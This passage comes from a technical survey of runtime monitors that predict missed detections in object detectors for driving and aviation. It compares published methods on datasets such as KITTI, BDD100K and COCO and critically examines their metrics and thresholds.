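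The backbone runs before the RPN, so it has already computed features at the car's position. If the visible half of the car is 80 pixels wide and 48 pixels high, it covers about 15 cells of the feature map, and some of their features may respond to a wheel or a window. The low objectness score reflects only the RPN's small set of weights, which were trained to pick good boxes. A classifier trained on the detector's misses could weigh the same features differently. SAFE also reads backbone layers, but only inside reported boxes, so it can't use the features of a car that the detector missed.

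Most of the COCO objects without a proposal were small, and small objects are harder to recover. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide is narrower than a single cell when cells lie 16 pixels apart. Earlier backbone layers have finer grids and may keep more of such an object, but their features are less specific to people or cars.

### Classifying regions with strong features

One way to use the feature map is to look for places where it responds strongly although the detector reported nothing. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, built a monitor of this kind for traffic signs. Their detector was SSD, a one-stage detector, and the monitor used 33 of its feature maps, each with 64 by 64 positions. It works as follows:

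1. Take one feature map, which the developer has chosen by trial, and keep the highest value across its channels at each position.
2. Set high values to 1 and the rest to 0, then draw a box around each connected area of 1s. These areas are the excited regions.
3. Keep only the regions where the detector reported no sign.
4. For each region, record the highest value of every channel in all 33 maps, which gives 4,640 numbers.
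5. Pass these numbers to a small classifier, which decides whether the region holds a missed sign.

In training, a region counts as a missed sign if its IoU with a labelled sign is at least 0.5. All other regions are negative examples, such as a patch of bright leaves that produces strong activations in the backbone.

Rahman and colleagues compared the monitor with two others that check the low-scored boxes SSD rejected. One uses a separate image classifier trained on such boxes, and the other uses dropout sampling to measure how certain a traffic-sign classifier is about each box. The table gives precision, the share of alarms that are correct, when each monitor catches 80% of the missed signs among its candidates. The images come from a Belgian dataset, with simulated rain and fog.

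| Conditions | Excited regions | Classifier on rejected boxes | Dropout on rejected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 49.0% | 28.9% |
| Rain | 89.1% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| Fog | 76.5% | 26.0% | 9.0% |

On German images, which the monitor had not trained on, its precision was 90.8% in normal conditions, 83.0% in rain and 79.3% in fog.

Lowering the detector's threshold would not have solved the problem. At a threshold of 0.5, SSD missed about 25% of the Belgian signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. To bring the miss rate back to 25% in bad weather, a developer would have had to accept every box that SSD generated.

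The 80% recall, however, is calculated only over excited regions. A missed sign that excites no region is left out, just as an object without a proposal is in a proposal-based monitor, so the monitor could catch well below 80% of all missed signs. Precision also depends on how many harmless candidates each monitor has to reject, so the features alone may not explain the large gap in the table.

Traffic signs are also a favourable case, because their colours and shapes are designed to stand out. A car behind a hedge may produce weaker activations in the map than the hedge does. None of the steps requires a one-stage detector, so a developer could apply them to the backbone of Faster R-CNN, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

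### Predicting misses from outside the detector

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, argue that some missed objects leave no excited region, so their monitor runs a separate network on the image instead of using the detector's features. To train this network, the developer runs the detector on labelled images and uses the cars it missed as targets. The network predicts the centre, height and width of each missed car. It also predicts a rectangle that should contain all of them, which helps it focus on a small part of the image during training.

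The detector was an SSD trained on PASCAL VOC. On KITTI it missed 13,265 cars in 5,184 images, and the second network was trained on 70% of these images. On the test images, the second network found 88.1% of the missed cars, and 82.0% of its boxes were correct. The 88.1% recall covers every missed car in those images, unlike the recall of the traffic-sign alarm. But every test image contained at least one missed car, so the precision doesn't include false alarms on images where the detector missed none.

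The result may be weak evidence of the detector's weaknesses, because the second network was trained on KITTI cars and the detector was not. An ordinary car detector trained on KITTI might have found many of the same cars, but Yang and colleagues did not include one for comparison. Their other tests make this explanation more likely. Adding the predicted boxes to the detector's output improved average precision on KITTI by more than 50%. The same step raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 8.2% on nuScenes, another driving dataset, and 4.8% on images from a video game. The measures differ, but the benefit seems much smaller outside KITTI.

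Yang and colleagues also checked how many misses have an obvious cause. They ran two detectors on KITTI data and counted the missed objects that were largely hidden, cut off by the image border, at least 50 metres away or at most 25 pixels tall. For each detector, more than 28% of the missed objects had none of these problems, so a monitor that only recognises difficult scenes would overlook many misses. The two detectors also missed different objects in the same images, so a monitor trained for one detector may not suit another.

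### Predicting a drop in average precision

A monitor that only judges how well the detector is doing on the whole image doesn't have to find the object. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) calculated Faster R-CNN's mAP for each image and labelled the images with the lowest values as failures. Their monitor computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the backbone's last layer over all positions. A small classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the image is a failure.

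This pooling discards most of the feature map's information about a single object. Suppose one feature has a value of 4 on the hidden car's 15 cells and 0 on the other 2,385 cells of the road image. Its mean is 0.025, and its maximum is 4, but the open car alone would produce the same maximum. Without positions, the monitor can't check whether a strong feature belongs to a reported box, so it has to rely on patterns in the whole scene.

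Rahman and colleagues compared the pooled features with those of two networks unrelated to the detector, one trained to classify objects in photographs and the other to recognise kinds of places. They also counted the boxes with a confidence above 0.5, assuming that crowded images are harder. The table gives the AUROC for separating failures from other images, for two backbone sizes.

| Information used | KITTI, ResNet-18 | KITTI, ResNet-50 | BDD100K, ResNet-18 | BDD100K, ResNet-50 |
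|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled detector features | 90.2% | 84.6% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| Object classifier | 85.1% | 83.1% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Place classifier | 79.9% | 82.3% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Box count, reversed | 87.2% | 89.0% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

The published AUROC of the box count was far below 50%, at 12.8% and 11.0% on KITTI. Reversing the order of such a score makes it a good one, and the last row shows the reversed values. Flagging images with few confident boxes would have worked about as well as the pooled features on KITTI, but much worse on BDD100K.

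In each column, the better of the two unrelated networks came within 1.5 to 6.7 points of the detector's own features. Most of the signal therefore seems to reflect properties of the image, such as poor light or an unusual street, and can be measured without the detector. The detector's features add some signal, but less than their high AUROC suggests.

Average precision can also change sharply between two nearly identical video frames, which would cause needless alarms. A follow-up paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), therefore predicted mAP over a window of 10 frames, using all the backbone's layers. The detector, the monitor and the test each used a different driving dataset. For Faster R-CNN, the AUROC for detecting an mAP below 0.4 was 87.3% to 92.9%, compared with at most 64.4% for a monitor that used only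 the last layer. For RetinaNet, it was 86.0% to 91.7%. The monitor added about 3 milliseconds to the detector's running time of 28 milliseconds.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. In one Faster R-CNN test, the monitor caught 95% of the failures with false alarms on 6.4% of the other windows. These rates imply an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.936 = 0.889$, but the paper reports 0.873. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the comparison with the last layer.

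### Activation patterns in one-stage and two-stage detectors

*Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) keeps the positions that pooling discards. Its monitor sets the weakest values in the last feature map to zero, then passes the whole map to a second network, a ResNet-18. Zeroing weak values comes from OOD detection, where it had helped image classifiers recognise unfamiliar inputs. The monitor zeroes 90% of the values on KITTI and 75% on BDD100K. An image counts as an error if the detector's mAP on it is below 0.5.

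The table compares this monitor with one that uses the unmodified map and one that uses the pooled statistics of Rahman and colleagues. Each cell gives AUROC, then the share of error images that the monitor did not flag.

| Detector and dataset | Pooled statistics | Whole map | Map without weak values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 84.0%, 43.0% | 81.5%, 37.4% | 83.0%, 35.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 82.5%, 35.0% | 76.2%, 24.1% | 76.8%, 16.8% |
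| FCOS, KITTI | 83.2%, 31.6% | 80.7%, 36.7% | 84.1%, 49.0% |
| FCOS, BDD100K | 83.7%, 19.8% | 77.9%, 24.4% | 81.0%, 10.7% |
| YOLOv8, KITTI | 90.1%, 20.7% | 85.6%, 30.6% | 92.0%, 8.3% |
| YOLOv8, BDD100K | 76.9%, 32.1% | 81.4%, 23.2% | 81.8%, 32.6% |

FCOS and YOLOv8 are one-stage detectors, and the results show no consistent difference between them and Faster R-CNN. This is unsurprising, since the monitor uses only backbone features, not proposals.

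For Faster R-CNN, the pooled statistics had the highest AUROC on both datasets, while the map without weak values left fewer errors unflagged. Yatbaz and colleagues prefer the map for safety. But the share of unflagged errors depends on the threshold, and lowering it for the pooled statistics would also catch more errors but cause more false alarms. The table doesn't show which monitor catches more errors at the same false-alarm rate.

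The monitors mainly recognised images on which the detector did very badly. With YOLOv8 on KITTI, raising the mAP threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 counted milder failures as errors too and lowered the AUROC from 95.0% to 63.8%.

They also transferred poorly. For Faster R-CNN, monitors trained on one dataset and tested on the other had AUROCs between 43% and 66%. Rahman and colleagues reported 82.5% for the same pooled statistics when moving from KITTI to BDD100K with the same backbone size, but only 58.7% in the other direction. The two teams defined failures differently, which may explain part of the gap. Developers should still test the monitor on the roads where it will run.

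### Labelling any missed object as an error

Mean average precision (mAP) is a poor label for missed objects because it averages over objects and classes. Suppose an image shows ten cars and two pedestrians, and the detector finds everything except one car, with no spurious boxes. The average precision is 0.9 for cars and 1 for pedestrians, so the miss lowers the mAP from 1 to 0.95. If another image shows one car and one pedestrian and the detector misses the pedestrian, the mAP drops to 0.5. This difference may be why images with few boxes were so often failures on KITTI.

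The mAP can also fall when the detector misses nothing. If an image contains one car, and the detector finds it but gives two shadows higher "car" scores, the precision at the real car's rank is 1/3, and so is the mAP. Conversely, Yatbaz and colleagues show a KITTI image in which Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist but the mAP stayed high enough for the image to count as correct.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) uses a stricter label. It counts a frame as an error if at least one labelled object has no detection of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Under this label, the ten-car image is an error and the image with the two shadows is not.

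The Layer Feature Attention method averages the features of each of the backbone's four stages over all positions. A small transformer learns how much weight to give each stage and predicts whether the frame is an error frame. The table compares this method with a monitor that uses only the last stage. Each cell gives AUROC, then the share of error frames that the monitor failed to flag.

| Detector and dataset | Layer Feature Attention | Last stage only |
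|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 84.2%, 19.9% | 79.3%, 19.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 71.6%, 3.1% | 69.7%, 4.2% |
| DETR, KITTI | 91.2%, 21.0% | 89.1%, 6.0% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 80.5%, 13.2% | 77.4%, 33.3% |

With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the method misses only 3.1% of the error frames, but only by flagging a great many frames. At that miss rate, an AUROC of 71.6% implies false alarms on at least 26% of the error-free frames, and on more than half if the ROC curve has an ordinary shape.

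Much of the gain on KITTI came from using several stages. When Keser and Knoll joined the features of all four stages without attention, the AUROC for Faster R-CNN was 82.1%. The full method gave half its weight to the second stage on KITTI and two thirds to the third stage on BDD100K. These weights are consistent with the idea that finer grids keep traces of objects that the last stage loses, but they don't prove it.

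Keser and Knoll suggest that some false alarms point to gaps in the labels. In one of their two examples, the detector found distant vehicles that nobody had labelled, and in the other it found an unlabelled bicycle. The monitor's warning of a miss was still wrong in both cases, because the detector had found the objects.

Keser and Knoll's results also combine all causes of a miss. A monitor could therefore reach these figures by recognising only the frames in which the head rejected a good proposal, while failing on every object that had no proposal. Sorting the missed objects with the algorithm of Miller and colleagues would show whether this happens for Faster R-CNN.

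The stricter label creates a problem of its own in crowded scenes. If the detector misses each object with probability $m$, independently of the others, a frame with $n$ objects is an error with probability

$$1 - (1 - m)^n.$$

With $m = 0.1$, this is 10% for one object, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. A monitor could therefore do well by estimating how many objects are in the scene, without any information about which ones the detector missed.

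Some evidence suggests that this happens in real data. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used the same kind of label for a LiDAR detector and found that its highest confidence score predicted errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 43.6%. They say this is probably because error frames contain more objects, so at least one of them tends to have a high score. Their own monitor, which tracks backbone statistics over four frames, reached an AUROC of 70.4%, but when set to catch 95% of the error frames, it raised false alarms on 76% of the others.

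### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add information from DINO, a vision foundation model that learned general image features without labels. The detector is YOLOv8l, a large one-stage detector, so the results may not carry over to Faster R-CNN. One small network turns the detector's features into a vector of 64 numbers, and another does the same with DINO's description of the image. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

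$$s = \frac{e_{\text{det}} \cdot e_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert e_{\text{det}}\rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{DINO}}\rVert}.$$

Training pushes the two networks' vectors together on images where the detector found every person and apart on images where it missed at least one. At run time, the monitor rejects an image if the vectors' similarity score is too low. Two random vectors with this many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so an input that confuses either network should trigger a warning.

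The team tested the monitor on 2,693 COCO images with 10,777 people. Without a monitor, YOLOv8l found 64.3% of the people. The team then set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector had found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. The monitor only removes images from the count and doesn't find any additional people.

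| Monitor | Trained on misses | Person recall, accepted COCO images |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | 65.1% |
| GRAM | No | 65.4% |
| ViM | No | 65.5% |
| Classifier on DINO features | Yes | 69.1% |
| Classifier on both sets of features | Yes | 83.7% |
| Full method | Yes | 84.5% |

Two of the OOD scores tested were GRAM, which measures how unusual the correlations between features are, and ViM, which measures how much of the features lies outside the usual directions of variation. These two and nearest-neighbour distance barely improved on having no monitor. Their AUROCs for separating safe from unsafe images were between 52.5% and 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for the full method. This is strong evidence that a missed person in an ordinary COCO photograph rarely makes the whole image look unfamiliar.

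A plain classifier using both the detector's and DINO's features came within 0.8 points of the full method, so the angle matters little. The experiments don't show how much DINO contributes, because no classifier trained on misses used only the detector's features.

Some, possibly most, of the improvement could come from rejecting crowded images. Suppose a detector runs on 100 images. Eighty contain two people each, and the detector finds 135 of these 160 people. The other 20 contain twelve people each, and the detector finds 122 of these 240, missing at least one person in each image. Its overall recall is 257 out of 400, or 64.3%. A monitor that rejects every image with more than ten people raises recall to 135 out of 160, or 84.4%, with no false alarms, because every rejected image contains a miss.

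The numbers are invented, apart from the average of four people per image and the overall recall, which match the COCO test. They show that counting people could in principle achieve the whole gain. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images the monitor accepted or how well counting people would have done. Dark or blurred images could have the same effect. Comparing safe and unsafe images with the same number of people would show how much the monitor detects beyond crowding.

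When the monitor rejects a crowded image, its warning is correct. But a vehicle needs its detector most in busy streets, and a monitor that rejects most images of them would leave the vehicle without usable detections there.

The benefit was also much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six sets that included cartoons, sketches and bad weather, average person recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for nearest-neighbour distance. In bad weather, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, which contradicts its results.

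### Warnings without a location

The traffic-sign alarm and the predictor of missed cars both mark a region that a second classifier could check. The other monitors give one score for the whole frame or window. If one of them flags a frame, the vehicle can slow down or hand control to the driver, but it can't steer around the missed object because it has no location for it. The score also doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian in the lane from a missed parked car 80 metres away.

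A frame-level monitor gives no location, so it is hard to tell whether the missed object triggered the flag. The monitor might flag a road image because of a deer or low sun, and the evaluation would count a success because the detector also missed a car behind a hedge.

A developer can make the warning more specific by counting fewer objects in the label. Zimmermann and colleagues count only people. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues count only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which labels about 15% of their test frames as errors. A warning from their monitor therefore refers to a missed object near the vehicle's path, but the monitor's high false-alarm rate shows that such misses are hard to predict from backbone statistics.

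## Combining the signals and setting the alarm thresholds

Objectness, the head's classification and an OOD score can each be explained in several ways for a given region, but combining them rules out some explanations. The table below combines them for a single proposal, using the distance to the nearest known class, excluding background, as the OOD score. The diagnoses are inferred from how each signal works, and nobody appears to have checked them against labelled regions.

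| Objectness | Head's verdict | OOD score | Likely diagnosis | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Known class | Low | Correct detection | A lookalike, such as a zebra labelled "horse", or a box on part of an object |
| High | Known class | High | Unknown object with a known label, such as the deer | A pedestrian in a costume, or a badly placed box on an ordinary car |
| High | Background | Low | Missed object, such as the bicycle | Part of an object that the detector has already reported |
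| High | Background | High | Ignored unknown object, such as the mattress | A fence post or other background with strong edges |
| Low | Known class | Low | Correct detection of a small object | Background beside a real object, such as water next to a boat |
| Low | Known class | High | Spurious detection, such as the "car" on the shadow | A real object in unusual light |
| Low | Background | Low | Loose box near a known object | A missed object that the RPN also scored low, such as the hidden car |
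| Low | Background | High | Ordinary background | An unknown or well-hidden object that triggered none of the signals |

Three rows stay ambiguous no matter how the thresholds are set. One contains both the deer and the costumed pedestrian, another contains the mattress and the fence post, and the third contains the hidden car and the loose boxes that surround every detected car. A monitor can narrow down the "missed object" row by ignoring proposals inside reported boxes, but many of its flags will still be wrong because true background is much more common than missed objects.

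The last row contains most of the 1,000 proposals, so a monitor can't flag it, even though some mattresses will end up there. No row covers objects without a proposal.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

When two signals agree, the strength of their combined evidence depends on whether they can fail separately. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the regions assigned to background holds a missed object, and that high objectness and a low OOD score are each five times as common on missed objects as on true background. If the two signals were independent both among missed objects and among true background, a region with both would have odds of 25 to 99 of holding a missed object, or a probability of about 20%. If the OOD score added no information beyond objectness, the odds would be 5 to 99, or about 5%, the same as with high objectness alone.

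Faster R-CNN probably falls between these extremes, because its two stages share a feature map and training labels, and the usual OOD scores use either that map or the head's features.

This dependence can hide an error. For example, fog weakens the edges of a car across the whole feature map. The RPN then gives the car a low objectness score, the head classifies it as background, and its features lie far from those of a clearly visible car. All three signals match the last row of the table, so the car is treated as ordinary background. A printed patch that corrupts the shared features could hide an object in the same way, which is why DetectorGuard computes objectness with a separate network.

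### Adding up the losses of both stages

The most direct test of combining signals from the two stages comes from work on finding annotation errors. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) computed each stage's training loss for every box and added the two. A large sum means the detector and the label disagree. They also passed the labelled boxes to the second stage, so every label had at least one prediction to compare with.

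The method was tested on clear daytime images from BDD100K, with errors planted in 20% of the labels. The table gives the AUROC for finding each kind of error with a two-stage detector trained on the original labels. The last column gives the loss that should react, according to the argument for the method.

| Planted error | Summed loss | Detection score | Entropy | Loss that should react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
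| Missing label | 94.9% | 96.1% | 51.5% | Objectness loss, first stage |
| Wrong class | 99.7% | 98.4% | 50.6% | Class loss, second stage |
| Misplaced box | 65.5% | 51.8% | 61.2% | Box losses, both stages |
| Label on background | 98.5% | 66.3% | 98.1% | Objectness and class losses |
| All four together | 96.3% | 76.8% | 71.7% | |

The sum was the only score that worked reasonably well on every type of error, although misplaced boxes remained hard to find. The published results cover only the sum, so the last column's account of which loss detects which error is reasoned from the losses rather than measured. For missing labels, where objectness should help most, the detection score alone did slightly better than the sum. Missing labels are also the errors most like missed objects, because the detector's first stage finds something that the list of objects leaves out.

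When the detector trained on labels with the same share of planted errors, the AUROC of the sum fell from 96.3% to about 92%.

On real datasets, the sum often flagged the detector's own mistakes. Among the 200 highest losses on COCO, Schubert and colleagues found only one missing label, partly because many of those losses came from correctly labelled objects that the detector had missed. After they excluded boxes that overlapped a label, 61% of the top 200 on COCO and 71.5% on PASCAL VOC contained at least one annotation error. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) used the same loss alongside MetaDetect to identify possible label errors.

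A running detector has no labels, but a developer could use its final output instead, as the gradient method of Riedlinger and colleagues does for reported boxes. A proposal with objectness $o$ and background probability $p_{\text{bg}}$ that matches no reported box would then have the loss

$$-\ln(1-o) - \ln p_{\text{bg}}.$$

With the earlier invented values for unmatched proposals, the bicycle has a loss of 2.63, the mattress 1.74, the fence post 1.62 and the hidden car 1.47. Objectness makes up most of each sum, so the mattress ranks above the fence post, but the hidden car comes last. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

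### Using earlier frames

Video offers evidence that doesn't depend only on the current feature map. Maag (2021), in *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates*, combined a search for missed objects with a filter for spurious ones, using Mask R-CNN and a one-stage network called YOLACT. The method has three steps:

1. Run the network with a low score threshold and track each object from frame to frame.
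2. If a tracked object disappears, predict its position from its earlier path and add it back, for at most ten frames.
3. Give every object, including the added ones, to a classifier that uses its size, shape, depth, score and movement to remove likely spurious detections.

The order of the steps matters because the second one creates many spurious objects. On street scenes from KITTI and a pedestrian-tracking dataset, Maag reports a better trade-off between missed and spurious objects than with a plain score threshold. The method could keep track of a car that drives behind a hedge, but it can't recover one that was already behind the hedge when the hedge came into view, because a track needs several earlier detections.

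### When discarding uncertain boxes helps

Removing suspicious boxes also removes some correct ones, and each of those can become a missed object. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the developer set a budget for either missed or spurious detections, then chooses the uncertainty threshold that minimizes the other. The developer might require it to keep at least 95% of correct detections while removing as many spurious ones as possible, or to remove at least 95% of spurious detections while keeping as many correct ones as possible.

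Let $C$ be the number of correct detections, $F$ the number of spurious ones and $M$ the number of missed objects before filtering. If the filter keeps a share $i$ of the correct detections and removes a share $m$ of the spurious ones, precision does not fall as long as

$$1 - i \le m.$$

Recall can only fall, because the filter adds no boxes. For the F1 score not to fall, the filter must meet a stricter condition:

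$$(1-i)(F + C + M) \le mF.$$

Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 objects and reports 200 spurious boxes. A filter keeps 95% of the correct boxes and removes half of the spurious ones. The filter meets both conditions, since 0.05 is less than 0.5 and $0.05 \times 1{,}200 = 60$ is less than 100. The F1 score rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

Now suppose that a spurious box costs 1 unit, for needless braking, and a missed object costs 10.

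| | Missed objects | Spurious detections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 200 | 2,200 |
| After filtering | 240 | 100 | 2,500 |

The filter removes 100 spurious detections and creates 40 missed objects, so it is worthwhile only if a missed object is less than 2.5 times as harmful as a spurious detection. A filter can therefore meet both conditions and still make the vehicle less safe. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues set budgets on counts because the actual harm is hard to define, but the developer's choice of budget still implies a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is.

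The experiments used EfficientDet-D0, a one-stage detector, and combined the entropy of the class probabilities with the predicted uncertainty of the box edges. When allowed to discard at most 5% of correct detections, the filter removed 72% of the spurious detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes. Lowering that limit to 2% roughly halved the number of spurious detections removed.

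The high figure on KITTI is of limited use because there were only 2% as many spurious detections as correct ones. For every 1,000 correct detections, the filter would remove about 14 spurious boxes and 50 correct ones, which fails the F1 condition. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that their conditions held on KITTI only at a strict IoU threshold of 0.8, which counts more boxes as wrong. On BDD100K, where there were 31% as many spurious detections as correct ones, the filter would remove about 118 spurious boxes for the same 50 correct ones.

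They also describe the drawback as an increase of up to 5% in missed detections, but the 5% is a share of the correct detections. In the example above, losing 5% of the correct detections increases missed detections by 20%.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Rejecting a whole image leads to a similar trade-off. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured it for a detector that finds the runway during an aircraft's landing. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a spurious one, with an IoU threshold of 0.7. They then used three measures, each a share of all images:

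- **Safety gain:** the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's own error rate, so the three measures show how much of the original risk remains and how much useful output the monitor discards.

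The study compared three monitors for YOLOv5-n, a small one-stage detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned limits. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third applies box abstraction to the detector's logits. The last column, calculated here from the other figures, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

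| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Box abstraction | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The larger gain from using all three is therefore weak support for Dario and colleagues' view that the monitors complement each other. Only the box-abstraction monitor did clearly better than chance on its own. The study concludes that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

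The results changed on corrupted images. In the densest simulated fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The image-property monitor caught 96% of these errors, but only by rejecting 95% of all images. The box-abstraction monitor caught 27% of the errors.

With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the box-abstraction monitor caught 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the images the detector got right. The monitor may have missed so many errors because the noise often removed the runway's box, leaving it nothing to check. Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness to its dependence on the detector, and recommend checking the image first. Their detector has no proposal stage, but Faster R-CNN's two stages share a backbone, so monitors that read either stage face the same risk.

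### Scoring rejection and detection together

A monitor that rejects every difficult image will make the detector look accurate on the rest. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes a task that scores both the choice to accept or reject each image and the detections on accepted images, which must have accurate boxes and calibrated confidences.

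The test for everyday objects uses 45,000 images with known objects, copies of those images corrupted at three levels of severity, and 110,000 images without known objects. The detector loses points for rejecting the original images or their moderately corrupted copies, and for accepting images without known objects. It can reject the most severely corrupted copies without penalty.

The final score is the harmonic mean of three parts: the accuracy of the accept-or-reject decisions, the quality of detections on ordinary images and their quality on corrupted ones. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest part, so a detector can't make up for poor boxes by rejecting images well. Detection quality itself combines calibration with an error measure called LRP,

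$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + \sum_j (1 - q_j)}{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + N_{\text{TP}}},$$

where $N_{\text{FP}}$, $N_{\text{FN}}$ and $N_{\text{TP}}$ are the numbers of spurious detections, missed objects and correct detections. The quality $q_j$ of a correct box rises from 0 at the IoU threshold to 1 for a perfect fit. With five correct boxes of quality 0.6, two spurious boxes and three missed objects, LRP is $(2 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

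Oksuz and colleagues used the three most confident boxes in each image to decide whether to reject it. A box with confidence $p$ has uncertainty $1-p$, and the image's uncertainty is the average over the three boxes. For Faster R-CNN, this average separated images with known objects from the others with an AUROC of 94.1%. Summing the uncertainty of all boxes gave only 20.9%, because the many low-confidence boxes in each image outweighed the few confident ones.

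The complete Faster R-CNN system scored 87.7% for rejection, 38.5% for detection on ordinary images and 26.2% on corrupted ones, giving a final score of 39.7%. The best detector in the test, Deformable DETR, reached 43.5%. Recalibrating the confidences raised Faster R-CNN's score by 2.6 points but did not change its LRP.

The monitor rejects images without confident boxes, so its high score for rejection doesn't mean that it recognises missed objects. An empty road has no confident boxes either, and if the detector misses the only pedestrian on that road, the image's uncertainty may be the same as if the road were empty. Oksuz and colleagues set the rejection limit using ordinary images with the labelled objects blanked out, which tunes the system to reject scenes that lack known objects.

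### Conformal control of missed objects

Conformal risk control uses labelled calibration images to choose a threshold that keeps an average error below a limit. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to detectors. In the simplest case, let $L_i(t)$ be the share of objects in calibration image $i$ that the detector misses at a confidence threshold of $t$. With $n$ images and a limit of $\alpha$, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

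$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the losses must total no more than 9. If they total 14 at a threshold of 0.30, 10.5 at 0.20 and 8.8 at 0.15, the developer would choose 0.15 from these three. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 10%, whatever the detector's architecture.

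The proof assumes that calibration and test images are independent draws from the same distribution. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) states a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability. Lee and colleagues' method for controlling false alarms by box type also needs this condition. The training images may come from a different distribution, so a developer can calibrate an existing detector on images from new roads. But the guarantee does not cover a threshold that is calibrated on clear days and then used in fog.

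Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over images and possible calibration sets. Andéol and colleagues give images without objects a loss of zero, so if half the images are empty, a 10% limit allows the detector to miss an average of 20% of the objects in the others.

Many conformal methods don't control missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a guarantee for boxes that already match an object doesn't cover objects without a match. Andéol and colleagues first choose a confidence threshold that keeps enough boxes, using losses that depend on the number of boxes but not their positions, so five boxes on shadows would satisfy this step in an image with five cars. A second step enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the true objects, and a third adds class labels to each box until they are likely to include the right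 one.

With DETR on COCO and a 2% limit on the shortfall in boxes, the measured shortfall was 1.8%. To stay within the limit, the first step kept about 19 boxes per image, although COCO images contain about 7 objects on average.

Lowering the threshold cannot recover a car that the RPN never proposed. The proof for the simple case requires the loss to be at or below the limit at the lowest threshold, which may not be true for Faster R-CNN. Miller and colleagues found that missing proposals, regressor errors and suppression together accounted for about 30% of the misses on COCO, or roughly 8.5% of all objects. Lowering the threshold would recover few of these. That detector probably couldn't meet a limit of 5%, even if the developer accepted every box it produced.

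Enlarging boxes avoids this problem only in theory. If several objects may share one box, the method can stretch the visible car's box until it also covers the hidden car, but such a box would be of little use to a vehicle. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that enlargement fails altogether on images without any detections.

A developer can instead calibrate the alarm of a monitor that reads the backbone. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* calibrates an alarm for whole images in this way to control its miss rate. For missed objects, the loss would be 1 if the detector misses an object in an image and the monitor raises no alarm, and 0 otherwise. With enough calibration images, the monitor can meet any limit on the average loss, because an alarm on every image would flag every miss. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a weak monitor would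 meet a strict limit by flagging nearly every image.
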